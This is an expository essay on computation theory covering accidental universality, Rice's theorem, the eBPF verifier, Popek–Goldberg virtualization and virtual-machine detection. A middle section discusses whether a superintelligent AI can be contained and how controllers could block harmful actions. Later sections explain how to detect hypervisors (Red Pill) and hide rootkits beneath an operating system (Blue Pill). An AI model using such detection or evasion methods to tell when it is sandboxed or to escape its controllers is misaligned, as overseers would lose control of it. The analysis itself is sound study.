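Cook's chain of translations, from Turing machine to tag system to cyclic tag system to Rule 110, originally slowed the simulated Turing machine exponentially. Woods and Neary, who called exponentially slow computations "exponentially boring" in their slides *Small semi-weakly universal Turing machines*, found a chain with only a polynomial slowdown.

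The x86 instruction `mov` copies a value from one place to another. It can't add, compare or jump. Stephen Dolan (2013), in *mov is Turing-complete*, showed that a program made of `mov` instructions, with a single jump at the end to start it again, can simulate any Turing machine. ("Turing-complete" is the usual word for a language or system that is universal apart from its finite memory.)

The program has to compare two symbols without a comparison instruction. Dolan represents each symbol by a memory address. The program writes 0 at the first address and 1 at the second, then reads the first again. If the addresses are the same, the second write has replaced the 0, and the program reads 1. Otherwise it reads 0. To act on the result, the program puts two values next to each other in memory and uses the 0 or 1 to choose which to load.

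On each pass, the program tries one rule of the simulated machine. If the rule doesn't apply, the program still runs the same instructions, but they move the tape one way and then back. Rojas had used the same idea for the Z3, where every branch runs but only one has any effect. To halt, the program reads from an invalid address and crashes.

Dolan ruled out the easy solution of using `mov` to write other instructions into memory and then running them. He suggested, as a joke, that Intel could remove every other instruction from its processors as long as someone else wrote the compiler. In 2015, Christopher Domas released a compiler that turns ordinary C programs into long sequences of `mov` instructions.

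Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, constructed a position in the trading card game from which play simulates a Turing machine. The first player wins if and only if the machine halts. Each creature on the table represents a square of the tape, and the creature's type is the symbol on that square. The machine's rules are cards that create one type of creature when another dies.

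Both decks are legal in tournaments. From this position on, neither player has any real choices, but no general method can determine who will win. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) makes a similar claim about a newer card game.

Nobody designed these systems to run other programs. But they can store an unlimited amount of information, what they store can affect what they do next, and something keeps them running. Many systems have all three properties, which is why universality so often arises by accident.

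### A text editor with and without macros

A plain text editor doesn't keep going. Each keystroke makes one change, and even "replace all" goes through the file once and stops.

Now add a command that takes a list of replacements and keeps applying them, one at a time, until none of them fits. Suppose that the list is

`A_` → `0B_`

`B_` → `1A_`

and the file contains only `A_`. The text becomes `0B_`, then `01A_`, then `010B_`, and so on. This is the two-rule Turing machine that writes 010101…, with the letters A and B for its states and an underscore for a blank square. Any other Turing machine's table can become a list of replacements in the same way, although a move to the left needs a separate replacement for each symbol that might be there. With this one command, the editor is universal.

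A user of the plain editor could make the same replacements by hand, but would then be supplying the loop. In an editor with a full macro language, a file can contain both the instructions and the loop. Emacs, which includes a version of the programming language Lisp, can run games and imitate a text terminal.

The difference matters to anyone who receives a file from a stranger. A plain text file is only something to read, but a word-processor document with macros is a program. In 1995 a virus called Concept began to spread through Microsoft Word documents. Working out what a document with macros will do means analysing a program in a universal language.

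### What universality costs

The proof about *Halts* shows that no method can determine, for every program in a universal language, whether that program will finish. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour.

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes. If two programs halt on the same inputs with the same outputs, either both have such a property or neither does. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide which programs have the property, unless all programs have it or none do.

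The proof turns any question about behaviour into a question about halting. Suppose that some program *q* has the property and that a program that never finishes doesn't. For any machine *T* and input *x*, build this program:

1. Run *T* on *x* and ignore the result.
2. Do what *q* does.

If *T* halts on *x*, the new program behaves exactly like *q* and has the property. If *T* doesn't halt, the new program never gets past the first line and lacks the property. A method for detecting the property would therefore decide halting. (If programs that never finish do have the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.)

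The theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, a restriction that short versions often leave out. One can easily check whether a program is longer than a page or contains a certain instruction. One can also check whether it stops within a thousand steps on a given input, by running it for that many steps. The theorem rules out only a method that always finishes and is right about every program, so it is still possible to prove that a particular program has some property.

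### Escaping Rice's theorem in Linux

The proof does not apply to a language in which every program finishes, because nobody can write the first line, "Run *T* on *x*", in it for an arbitrary *T*. Linux uses this idea to run other people's code in its kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake could crash the computer or expose everything in its memory.

The system, called eBPF, lets an administrator attach small programs to events in the kernel, such as the arrival of a network packet. Before the kernel accepts a program, its verifier checks that the program will always end and never access memory it shouldn't.

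The verifier goes through the program one instruction at a time without real data. For each register, it tracks the kind of value the register holds and the range the value could be in. At a branch, it follows both paths. For example, before a program can read byte 12 of a packet, it has to compare the packet's length with some number, say 14, and exit if the packet is shorter. On the path where the packet is long enough, the verifier records that the first 14 bytes are safe to read, so it allows the program to read byte 12.

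Without the comparison, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet on that network is much longer than 14 bytes and nothing could go wrong. The verifier avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem by accepting a program only if it can establish that the program is safe, rather than trying to sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe. As a result, programmers have to rewrite many harmless programs until the verifier can establish that they are safe.

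Loops were harder to allow. At first, the verifier rejected any jump back to an earlier instruction, so every program ran from top to bottom and stopped. Since 2019, it has accepted loops that it can follow to the end within a million instructions. For example, a loop that counts to 100 usually passes, but the verifier rejects one that keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 until the number reaches 1. The verifier can't find a limit on how long that loop might run, and mathematicians haven't found one either.

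The guarantee applies to each run separately, but a program can save data between runs, and the kernel will run it again for the next packet, so a computation can continue over many packets. A program that passes can still do something unwelcome, such as discarding every packet. The verifier is also a complicated program itself. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul showed that it miscalculated the possible range of some 32-bit values, which allowed a program that had passed the check to read and write kernel memory.

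Giving up universality also has a drawback. A language in which every program finishes can't contain its own interpreter, at least if its programs can handle one another's texts as data. If it could, someone could write a program that takes a text *p*, interprets *p* with *p* as its input, and adds 1 to the answer. Given its own text, that program would have to return its own answer plus 1, which is impossible.

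### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagined testing the AI in perfect isolation and asked whether anyone could establish that letting it act would be harmless. Their argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program *R* on an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result.
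2. To contain it, a controller must block *R* whenever running it on *D* would harm humans, and must allow it otherwise. The controller therefore needs a procedure *Harm*(*R*, *D*) that always finishes with the right answer.
3. Consider a program called *HaltHarm*, which runs a Turing machine *T* on an input *I* and then calls a routine that harms humans. A Turing machine can't affect the outside world, so *HaltHarm* is harmful exactly if *T* halts on *I*.
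4. Applying *Harm* to *HaltHarm* would therefore decide halting, which is impossible. So *Harm* doesn't exist.
5. A superintelligence, they assume, can simulate a universal machine, takes inputs as complicated as the world, and has at least one harmful action available. No algorithm can therefore contain it in every case.

The first four steps are a valid proof, essentially the same as the proof of Rice's theorem. The fifth step is more doubtful, and so is the requirement in the second step that the controller never block anything harmless.

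*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, begins by distinguishing arbitrary programs from particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have formally verified much more complicated software.

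An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used now supports this reply. To show how hard even tiny programs are to analyse, they pointed to Turing machines with five states and two symbols. About 40 of these seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that settled which of the five-state machines halt when started on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The undecidability of halting in general didn't prevent this proof, although some six-state machines already lead to very hard unsolved problems in mathematics.

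The distinction between arbitrary and particular programs isn't enough by itself, though. *HaltHarm* is a particular program only a few lines long, yet it is undecidable which inputs make it harmful. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make a similar argument about AI agents that can run code. Their example is an agent that sends a computer a harmless program to run on the agent's input and, if that program finishes, sends a dangerous one to run. If the harmless program is universal, no algorithm can determine which inputs lead the agent to send the dangerous program.

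CSER's stronger reply is that engineers can design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Such an AI could solve difficult problems without being able to run every possible program. CSER compares it to a person with pencil and paper, who could in theory carry out any computation but in practice chooses only a few, for good reasons. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this kind of solution. They argued that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that problems like epidemics and climate change are too complex for such restrictions.

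They didn't show that solving those problems requires an unrestricted program, so CSER's reply holds as a claim about what is possible. It describes current practice less accurately. Franco and Gershenson note that companies now give their agents general-purpose computers and let them write and run their own code, mostly without direct supervision.

The second step requires more of a controller than safety does. A controller that blocks every program it can't prove harmless always finishes and, if its proofs are sound, never lets a harmful program through. The eBPF verifier works this way. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that any real controller must have some rate of error, but all of its errors can be cases where it blocks a harmless program.

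The difficulty is then to make the controller permissive enough to be useful and to state exactly what it has to prove. "Never reads past the end of the packet" is a precise property, but nobody has an equally precise definition of harming humans. The 2021 argument assumes that someone could write one.

Another reply is that real computers have finite memory. Without new input, a machine with *N* bits of memory must halt or start repeating within 2^*N* steps, so a checker can find out whether a program halts by running it and counting the steps. The checker needs only about twice the machine's memory, because the counter takes roughly *N* bits.

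But a program with just 300 bits of memory could take about 10^90 steps, more than any computer could ever run. Franco and Gershenson find that when an agent's memory and running time are limited, its safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for solving it. The claim that containment is incomputable is false when memory is finite, but finite memory doesn't make the computation feasible.

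A controller could let *HaltHarm* run *T* indefinitely and intervene only when the program calls the harmful routine, so it may not need to predict anything. A hypervisor similarly intervenes when a guest tries to use a device.

This works if the controller can recognise a harmful action when it comes. If the action is to run another program, Rice's theorem applies again, so no algorithm can determine in general whether that program behaves like a known dangerous one. A host can still refuse all network requests, whatever program they come from, without working out what any of them would do. That is enough only if the guest cannot reach the outside world except through the host.

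## Virtual machines at IBM and the Popek–Goldberg theorem, 1964–1974

An emulator can block any operation a guest attempts, but a hypervisor, which lets the guest run directly on the processor, can block only the operations that the processor passes to it. A group at IBM built a hypervisor in the 1960s. In 1974, Gerald Popek of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Robert Goldberg of Honeywell and Harvard published a simple condition under which a processor passes on enough operations for a hypervisor to work. Their paper, *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures*, also identifies two ways a program's results under a hypervisor may still differ from those on bare metal.

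### A whole computer for each user

Most computers of the early 1960s ran jobs in batches, and programmers could wait hours or days for their results. Time-sharing let several people use one computer at once from typewriter-like terminals. MIT had demonstrated a time-sharing system by the end of 1961. IBM's System/360 family, announced in April 1964, lacked the hardware for relocating programs in memory that MIT considered essential, and MIT chose a General Electric computer for its next system. *VM and the VM Community* (Varian, 1997) reports that Norman Rasmussen, who ran IBM's new research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided to build a time-sharing system for the System/360 anyway. Robert Creasy left MIT to lead the project.

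Time-sharing did little for people who wrote operating systems. An operating system has to control the entire machine, so no existing time-sharing system could safely let a user run one. Creasy recalls in *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System* that these programmers could write code at a terminal but needed a computer to themselves to test it, usually at night or on a weekend. In his Harvard thesis, *Architectural Principles for Virtual Computer Systems* (1973), Goldberg found it ironic that the people who developed operating systems often benefited from them least.

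Creasy and his colleague Les Comeau worked out a solution in the last week of 1964. They would give each user what looked like a complete System/360, with every instruction in IBM's published manual. A control program, CP-40, would divide the real machine among them. Most users would run CMS, a simple single-user operating system, but they could choose any other. Comeau writes in *CP/40* that the design let the team develop CP-40 and CMS at the same time, because the manual already defined how the two would fit together.

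System/360 processors had an unrestricted mode, in which a program could use every instruction, and a restricted mode. In restricted mode, the processor blocked any instruction that affected the whole machine or reported its status, and transferred control to a designated program. CP-40 ran everything inside a virtual machine, including the guest's operating system, in restricted mode and imitated each blocked instruction in software.

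CP-40 ran on a specially modified computer and went into regular use in January 1967. By April, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was using CP-40's successor, CP-67, every day. The laboratory had been struggling with IBM's official time-sharing system, which reputedly took ten minutes to log on the first user and crashed, on average, in less than ten minutes. IBM announced VM/370, a version of CP-67 for its next family of computers, on August 2, 1972.

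The designers wanted, among other things, a virtual machine identical to its real counterpart, but real machines of the same model could differ. CP-67 was meant for a System/360 Model 67, which the team didn't have, so they changed CP-40 to simulate one. The simulation included SLT, an instruction that searched lists. As Varian tells it, when they took CP-67 to a real Model 67, it crashed immediately on an SLT. The engineer on duty asked, "What's an SLT?" The instruction was optional, and his machine had been delivered without it.

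### Efficient, isolated, duplicate

Popek and Goldberg define a virtual machine as an "efficient, isolated duplicate" of the real one. A hypervisor, which they call a virtual machine monitor, has to provide three properties:

1. **Equivalence.** Any program has the same effect under the hypervisor as on the original machine, except for differences caused by timing or by the availability of resources.
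2. **Efficiency.** The real processor directly executes the great majority of the guest's instructions, without any action by the hypervisor.
3. **Resource control.** A guest can't use any resource that the hypervisor hasn't allocated to it, and the hypervisor can, under certain circumstances, take back what it has allocated.

The efficiency requirement excludes emulators, so the PC that DOSBox emulates is not a virtual machine in this sense, although most people would now call it one. The equivalence requirement excludes ordinary time-sharing operating systems, because the environment they give a program differs from the bare hardware.

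### A computer in four parts

To prove anything about hypervisors, Popek and Goldberg needed an exact model of a computer. They simplified the "third generation" machines of the 1960s, such as the System/360, until the state of a machine had only four parts:

*S* = (*E*, *M*, *P*, *R*)

- *E* is the contents of memory.
- *M* is the mode, either supervisor (*s*) or user (*u*).
- *P* is the program counter, which gives the address of the next instruction.
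- *R* is a pair of numbers (*l*, *b*), which give the place in real memory where the current program's memory begins and how many locations it has.

When a program uses address *a*, the processor checks that *a* is less than *b*, then goes to real location *l* + *a*. If *l* is 5,000 and *b* is 1,000, address 20 means real location 5,020, and address 1,000 is out of bounds. An instruction is a function that takes each state to another state. The model has no input or output devices and no interrupts, but Popek and Goldberg said one could add them later.

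An instruction "traps" if, instead of having its usual effect, it makes the processor save the current *M*, *P* and *R* in memory location 0 and load new values from location 1. Under a hypervisor, the new values switch the processor to supervisor mode, give access to all of memory, and point to the hypervisor's first instruction. The trap changes nothing else in memory, so the hypervisor can later reload the saved values and resume the guest. An out-of-bounds address also causes a trap, which Popek and Goldberg call a memory trap and treat separately.

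### Privileged and sensitive instructions

An instruction is *privileged* if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode, when the two states are otherwise identical and the instruction causes no memory trap in either. An instruction that does nothing in user mode instead of trapping isn't privileged, because the hypervisor can't intervene without a trap.

Whether an instruction is *sensitive* depends on what it does. There are two kinds:

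- A *control-sensitive* instruction can change *M* or *R* without a memory trap. An instruction that loads a new value into *R* is an example. If a guest could execute it directly, the guest could give itself the hypervisor's memory.
- A *behaviour-sensitive* instruction can have a different result depending on the mode or on where the program sits in real memory. To test for this, take two states in which the program and its data are the same, but with the program moved *x* locations along in memory, or running in another mode, or both. Execute the instruction in both. It is behaviour-sensitive if the program's memory or its program counter can then differ.

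Popek and Goldberg call every other instruction *innocuous*. Adding two numbers is innocuous, since the sum doesn't depend on the mode or on where in memory the numbers are.

Their main result, Theorem 1, is that one can build a hypervisor for a machine of this type if all its sensitive instructions are privileged. This condition requires every instruction that could interfere with the hypervisor or reveal it to trap in user mode.

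### An instruction that reveals its location

Suppose a processor has an instruction WHERE, which stores the value of *l* at a given address. An operating system on bare metal has all of memory, starting at 0, so *l* is 0 and "WHERE 7" writes 0 at address 7.

Now suppose a hypervisor occupies real locations 0 to 999 and the guest's memory starts at 1,000. If WHERE doesn't trap, the processor writes the true value of *l*, 1,000, to the guest's address 7. That address is now real location 1,007, but the guest can read it as usual. A program could therefore execute WHERE and print "real" if the result is 0 and "virtual" otherwise.

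If WHERE traps, the following happens instead:

1. The processor saves the guest's mode, program counter and *R* in location 0 and starts the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor looks up the instruction at the saved program counter and finds "WHERE 7".
3. It subtracts 1,000 from the saved value of *l* and writes the result, 0, in real location 1,007.
4. It adds 1 to the saved program counter and reloads the saved values, so the guest continues with its next instruction.

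The guest reads 0 at address 7, just as it would on bare metal. The only difference is that WHERE took perhaps dozens of instructions instead of one.

The System/360 Model 67 had an instruction of this type, which took an address in a program's memory and returned the corresponding physical location. Popek and Goldberg give it as an example of behaviour sensitivity. They also cite an instruction on the PDP-11/45, a minicomputer, that read from different parts of memory depending on the mode.

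### How the proof works

The proof constructs a hypervisor with three components. A dispatcher receives every trap and calls the code that handles it. An allocator handles attempts to change *R* and prevents any guest from getting memory that belongs to the hypervisor or another guest. The third component is a set of routines, one for each remaining privileged instruction, that reproduce the instructions' effects. The hypervisor runs in supervisor mode and every guest runs in user mode, so the hypervisor must also record which mode each guest would be in on a real machine.

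Popek and Goldberg then define a mapping *f* from the states of the bare machine to the states of the machine with a hypervisor. If the hypervisor takes up the first *k* locations, *f* does four things:

- It moves the contents of each memory location *i* to location *i* + *k*.
- It sets the mode to *u* and leaves the original mode to the hypervisor's record.
- It keeps *P* the same.
- It changes *R* from (*l*, *b*) to (*l* + *k*, *b*).

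The mapping *f* serves the same purpose as Lettieri's *interp* but goes in the opposite direction. Running the program and then applying *f* must give the same state as applying *f* first and then running the program under the hypervisor.

For an innocuous instruction, this follows from the definition, because applying *f* changes only the mode and *l* for the program, and the instruction's result can't depend on either. The theorem assumes that all sensitive instructions are privileged, so a sensitive instruction traps, and the hypervisor's routine then produces the right result. As with *interp*, agreement after every single instruction implies agreement after any finite sequence of them.

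The hypervisor also needs a correct routine for every privileged instruction, however strange. Popek and Goldberg show that one always exists, because the routine can be a table that lists every possible state of the guest and the state the instruction would produce. The table is finite because the guest has a finite number of states, but a guest with only 40 bits of memory would need more than a trillion entries. Popek and Goldberg describe such tables as a last resort and note that much simpler routines exist for all real instructions. The routine for WHERE, for example, is little more than a subtraction.

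Efficiency and resource control are easier to prove. Efficiency holds because innocuous instructions run directly, and resource control holds because the hardware traps any instruction that could change the guest's share of memory. Processor time isn't a resource in the model, so, according to a footnote, the hypervisor could let a guest's HALT instruction run directly. That would be unacceptable if several guests were sharing the machine.

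### Sufficient but not necessary

Popek and Goldberg's Theorem 1 shows that a processor can be virtualised if all its sensitive operations are privileged. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a blog post by a university teacher, summarises the theorem as "All sensitive operations must be privileged", which is a good rule for designing a processor but turns a sufficient condition into a necessary one. Popek and Goldberg also call their conditions "necessary and sufficient" in their conclusion, although earlier in the paper they give two reasons why Theorem 1's condition isn't necessary.

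In the WHERE example, the guest got a different answer only because the hypervisor occupied the beginning of memory. If the hypervisor is at the end instead, a guest can start at location 0, as it would on bare metal, and WHERE gives the right answer without trapping. This works for only one guest at a time, since two guests can't both start at location 0.

The other case is an instruction that traps only when it would do harm. Suppose a program in user mode can use an instruction to reduce its own *b*, but the instruction traps if the program tries to increase *b*. The instruction is sensitive, and it isn't privileged because it sometimes runs in user mode without trapping. Yet a guest can't use it to get more memory.

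### The PDP-10's missing trap

The PDP-10, a mainframe made by Digital Equipment Corporation, failed the condition because of its JRST 1 instruction. An operating system used it to switch to user mode and jump to an ordinary program at the same time. The instruction was control-sensitive because it changed the mode, but it didn't trap when run in user mode.

Under a hypervisor, the guest's operating system is already in user mode, but the hypervisor records it as being in supervisor mode. When the operating system executes JRST 1 to start an ordinary program, the processor only jumps and does not trap, so the hypervisor doesn't update its record.

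The mistake matters as soon as the ordinary program executes an instruction that does trap. An MIT guide to the PDP-10's jump instructions lists several, including JRST 4, which stops the processor. On a bare PDP-10, JRST 4 in an ordinary program would trap to the operating system, which could shut down the program and carry on. Under the hypervisor, the instruction traps to the hypervisor, which still has the virtual machine recorded as being in supervisor mode, so it does what the instruction would do in that mode and stops the entire virtual machine.

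Popek and Goldberg's solution for machines like this was what they called a hybrid virtual machine. Whenever the guest should be in supervisor mode, the hypervisor interprets all of its instructions in software, including innocuous ones. It therefore carries out JRST 1 itself and can update its record. When the guest should be in user mode, its instructions run directly. JRST 1 is harmless there because it switches to user mode, which the processor is already in. This method, Theorem 3 in the paper, needs traps only for instructions that are sensitive in user mode. Ordinary programs run as fast as before, but the guest's operating system runs at the speed of an emulator.

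According to Popek and Goldberg, very few computers of the time met the condition in Theorem 1. Researchers at UCLA used Popek and Goldberg's results to evaluate the PDP-11/45, then modified the machine so that it could run virtual machines. Many later designers paid less attention to the condition, and Intel's Pentium failed it. *RISC PopekGoldberg* (axio.ms, 2022) reports that in arguments over new processors, engineers still object to proposed instructions by saying "that's not Popek & Goldberg-compliant!"

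### A hypervisor inside a hypervisor

G. H. Mealy, a member of Goldberg's thesis committee, had once asked whether a virtual Model 67 could run under CP-67. Goldberg wrote that this question essentially started his research. Theorem 2 gives a general answer. A machine can run hypervisors inside one another if it can run a hypervisor at all and if that hypervisor can be written without timing dependencies.

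The proof is that a hypervisor is itself a program, and almost any program gives the same results under a hypervisor as on bare metal, so one hypervisor can run under another. The exceptions are programs that depend on timing, which the theorem excludes, and programs that run out of resources. Memory is the only resource in the model, so it limits the number of layers. If each hypervisor takes 20 kilobytes, a machine with 256 kilobytes has room for twelve, with 16 kilobytes left for a guest.

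Each layer also slows the program down. Suppose hypervisor A runs on the hardware, hypervisor B runs under A, and a program under B executes WHERE. The processor starts A, because A is the only hypervisor the hardware is set up to call. A then imitates the trap that B would have received on real hardware, by saving the program's values in B's location 0 and starting B. B computes the answer and tries to resume the program, but resuming it requires a privileged instruction, so the processor starts A again. One instruction has now caused two traps, and a third hypervisor would multiply the number further.

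Creasy explains that this arrangement let IBM's customers test a new version of the control program in a virtual machine while everyone else continued to work on the old one.

### The two exceptions

Popek and Goldberg's equivalence is weaker than transparency. Their theorem allows differences in timing and available resources, and a guest can use either to detect a hypervisor.

The proof leaves out timing. It compares the two machines when a program halts, not after a given number of steps, because the hypervisor may need many steps to imitate one instruction. The model also has no clock for a guest to read. Popek and Goldberg acknowledged that a program that relied on an instruction taking a certain time might give incorrect results, and assumed "for the time being" that there were no such programs.

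IBM's programmers had already run into one. OS/360, the main operating system for the System/360, wouldn't start under CP-40. Varian quotes one of the programmers, Dick Bayles, recalling that the team discovered after much trial and error that part of OS/360's start-up code depended on timing, which IBM's own design rules forbade. To get it to work, they had to simulate the start-up process in two stages. OS/360 observed a virtual machine in Lettieri's sense, since it behaved differently on one, although nobody had written it to detect them.

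A guest with a clock can make the difference much clearer by timing a thousand additions and then a thousand WHEREs. On bare metal, the two might take about equally long. Under a hypervisor, the additions run at full speed, but each WHERE causes a trap and could take a hundred times as long. An emulator slows down both, so the ratio between them may look fairly normal. The efficiency property thus makes a hypervisor easier to detect this way, because the guest can compare slowed instructions with ones that run at full speed.

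If a guest's only clock were a virtual one that stopped during every trap, the guest could not detect the delay. Later theorems about detection cover this condition in detail.

Resources are an exception because the hypervisor itself takes up memory. On a machine with 256 kilobytes, a hypervisor that uses 20 leaves 236 for the guest. Popek and Goldberg therefore compared the virtual machine with a smaller real one. A guest with 236 kilobytes gets the same results as it would on a real computer with 236 kilobytes, so the missing memory reveals the hypervisor only if the guest has other information about how much the machine should have.

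Like an emulator, a hypervisor can also hide a shortage of memory by keeping part of a guest's memory on disk. CP-40 gave each of its 14 virtual machines 256 kilobytes, as much as the real computer had in total. It divided memory into blocks of 4 kilobytes and moved them in and out as the guests needed them. An instruction that used a block that was not in memory had to wait for the disk, and a guest with a clock could measure the delay. If the guests together used too many blocks, the computer did little except move them, a problem now known as thrashing. John Harmon, a member of the team, remembered an afternoon when the machine stopped responding and he and his colleagues found in the machine room that "the disks were going like mad".

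## Detecting virtual PCs, 2000–2007

Intel didn't design the Pentium to run virtual machines, but by the late 1990s people wanted hypervisors for ordinary PCs, to run Windows and Linux side by side or try out programs they didn't trust. *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine* (Robin and Irvine, 2000) checked all of the processor's roughly 250 instructions against Goldberg's requirements and found 17 that are sensitive but don't trap. Programmers built hypervisors anyway, but one of the 17 let programs quickly detect that their PC was virtual.

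### Seventeen instructions

A Pentium has four privilege levels, called rings. An operating system normally runs in ring 0, the most privileged, and applications run in ring 3. A hypervisor needs ring 0 for itself, so it has to run the guest's operating system in a less privileged ring, which Robin and Irvine assume is ring 3.

Some of the 17 instructions reveal the change. For example, any program can use the PUSH instruction to copy the CS register to memory, and the two lowest bits of CS hold the current ring number. A guest operating system that does this reads 3 instead of 0, and may halt.

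Other instructions fail silently. An operating system can use POPF to turn off interrupts, the signals that make the processor pause its work to handle a device. If the operating system is running without enough privilege, POPF leaves the interrupt setting unchanged and doesn't report an error. The guest then runs as if interrupts were off, and the hypervisor can't correct this because no trap occurred. JRST 1 caused the same kind of problem on the PDP-10.

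The workaround was to inspect the guest's code before the processor ran it. Robin and Irvine describe how FreeMWare, an early open-source project, went about this:

1. The hypervisor reads ahead from the guest's next instruction until it reaches one of the 17, a branch, or code it has already checked.
2. If it has reached a problem instruction or a branch, it sets a breakpoint there, which will force a trap.
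3. The guest runs at full speed until it hits the breakpoint.
4. The hypervisor imitates a problem instruction in software. At a branch, it works out where the guest is going and starts reading ahead from there.

If the guest calculates a branch's destination as it runs, the hypervisor has to check that branch every time. A guest can also overwrite code that the hypervisor has already checked, so the hypervisor write-protects the memory containing that code, and any attempt to change it traps. Robin and Irvine doubted that anyone could make such a complicated hypervisor secure enough to keep classified and unclassified work apart on one PC.

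VMware's hypervisor translated the guest's kernel into safe code and kept the translations for reuse. It ran the guest's ordinary applications directly, since they rarely need any of the 17 instructions. An application that did use one got the physical processor's result.

### Red Pill

In November 2004, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska published a way for a program to detect VMware with a single instruction, SIDT, which was one of Robin and Irvine's 17 instructions. She called the method Red Pill, after the pill in *The Matrix* that shows the hero his world is simulated.

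When someone presses a key, the processor looks in a list called the interrupt descriptor table to find which routine to run. A register holds the list's address, and the SIDT instruction copies that address to memory, where any program can read it.

The host and the guest's operating system each have their own table, but the processor has only one register for a table's address. The register has to point to the host's table while the guest runs, or the host could lose control at the next interrupt. Loading a new address traps, so the hypervisor can step in when the guest tries to install its own table. But reading the address doesn't trap, so SIDT gives the guest the address of the host's table. This reveals the host's presence in the same way as WHERE, the made-up instruction that stored a program's true location in memory.

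The PC hypervisors of the time kept their tables at higher addresses than Windows or Linux normally did, so Red Pill only had to compare the address with a fixed cut-off. In *VMWare Detection?*, a message to a security mailing list, Polazzo (2004) passed on Rutkowska's announcement. Rutkowska wrote that she wasn't the first to discover the trick and claimed that it could detect "any VMM running on Pentium processor".

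That claim was too broad. Quist and Smith pointed out that the method, which they also credited to Tobias Klein, was effective on single-processor machines. On a machine with several processors, each has its own register and may have its own table, so the result can depend on which processor runs the program.

Quist and Smith proposed an improved check, and in March 2006 they announced it on the Bugtraq mailing list as a general way to detect virtual machines. Epler (2006), in *Generically Determining the Prescence of Virtual Machines*, replied that the code had reported a "native" machine in all 1,000 runs on a Linux system inside the emulator QEMU. He suspected that it detected some detail of VMware and its rival Virtual PC rather than virtualization in general.

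The output that Epler posted supports him. The address of the interrupt table was C044C000 in hexadecimal, in the range where Linux normally kept its kernel. An emulator carries out SIDT in software, so it can look up the guest's own value. Epler thought an add-on that runs some guest code directly might have been active, but he wasn't sure. The thousand runs add little to the first, because a program that reads an unchanged register gets the same result each time.

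Red Pill could fail on Virtual PC too. According to OpenRCE's *When the Red Pill is Hard to Swallow*, a programmer stepping through malware in a Virtual PC guest found that SIDT returned the same address as on his Windows XP host. A positive result from Red Pill was decent evidence of a hypervisor on a single-processor PC, but a negative result was very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

### A hypervisor underneath Windows

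Rutkowska and others were also interested in hypervisors as a way of hiding malware. A rootkit is software that conceals an intruder's presence on a computer. Most rootkits tamper with the operating system, where a security program may find the changes. But a security program in a guest operating system can't simply read an intruder's code in the hypervisor underneath.

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Michigan built SubVirt, a rootkit of this kind that used existing PC hypervisors. In a mailing list post that March, Rutkowska (2006) called it "quite funny" that Red Pill, which many people had considered malicious, could now detect an advanced rootkit.

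Meanwhile, Intel and AMD were adding support for hypervisors to their processors. The new chips had a separate guest mode, in which the guest's operating system can run in ring 0 and has its own values for registers such as the one SIDT reads. Red Pill then gets the same result as on bare metal. A hypervisor no longer has to inspect or translate the guest's code to deal with the 17 instructions, so it can be very small.

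Rutkowska (2006) used AMD's hardware virtualization for a rootkit called Blue Pill and promised "undetectable malware" in her talk that summer, *Subverting Vista Kernel For Fun And Profit*. Blue Pill moves the running operating system into a virtual machine without a restart. The operating system still uses the real disk and graphics card directly, so no strange virtual devices appear. By default, Blue Pill disappears when the computer restarts.

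AMD's extensions work only if a certain bit in a control register is on. Blue Pill intercepts any attempt to read the register and reports that the bit is off, but the interception takes time. On Rutkowska's machine, reading the register took about 90 ticks of the processor's clock without Blue Pill and about 2,100 with it. The hardware lets a hypervisor adjust the tick count that the guest reads, so she planned to subtract the extra 2,010.

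eWEEK's *Blue Pill Prototype Creates 100% Undetectable Malware* reported her main argument. If someone could write a general detector for AMD's virtual machines, it would mean that AMD's technology was "buggy". But a hypervisor can be entirely correct in Popek and Goldberg's sense and still differ from bare metal in its timing and in the resources it leaves for the guest. A detector that used those differences wouldn't reveal a bug in AMD's chip.

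Rutkowska and Tereshkin (2007), in *IsGameOver() Anyone?*, acknowledged that the plan to adjust the clock didn't work in practice, partly because the time spent in the hypervisor varies. They suggested instead following the guest's instructions one by one and calculating what the counter should show.

### The challenge

In June 2007, Thomas Ptacek, Nate Lawson, Peter Ferrie and Dino Dai Zovi, who had been working on detectors, challenged Rutkowska to a public contest at that summer's Black Hat security conference. Dai Zovi had written a similar rootkit for Intel processors. Virus Bulletin's *Challenge Blue Pill* (2007) gives the title of their planned talk as "Don't tell Joanna: the virtualized rootkit is dead".

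According to Slashdot's *Rutkowska Faces 'Blue Pill' Rootkit Challenge* (2007), the challengers would run their software on two laptops and identify the one with Blue Pill. If they were wrong, Rutkowska would keep the laptop. She replied that two machines were not enough, and a reader noted that guessing would succeed half the time. With ten laptops, each infected or left clean on the toss of a coin, a guess would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all of them.

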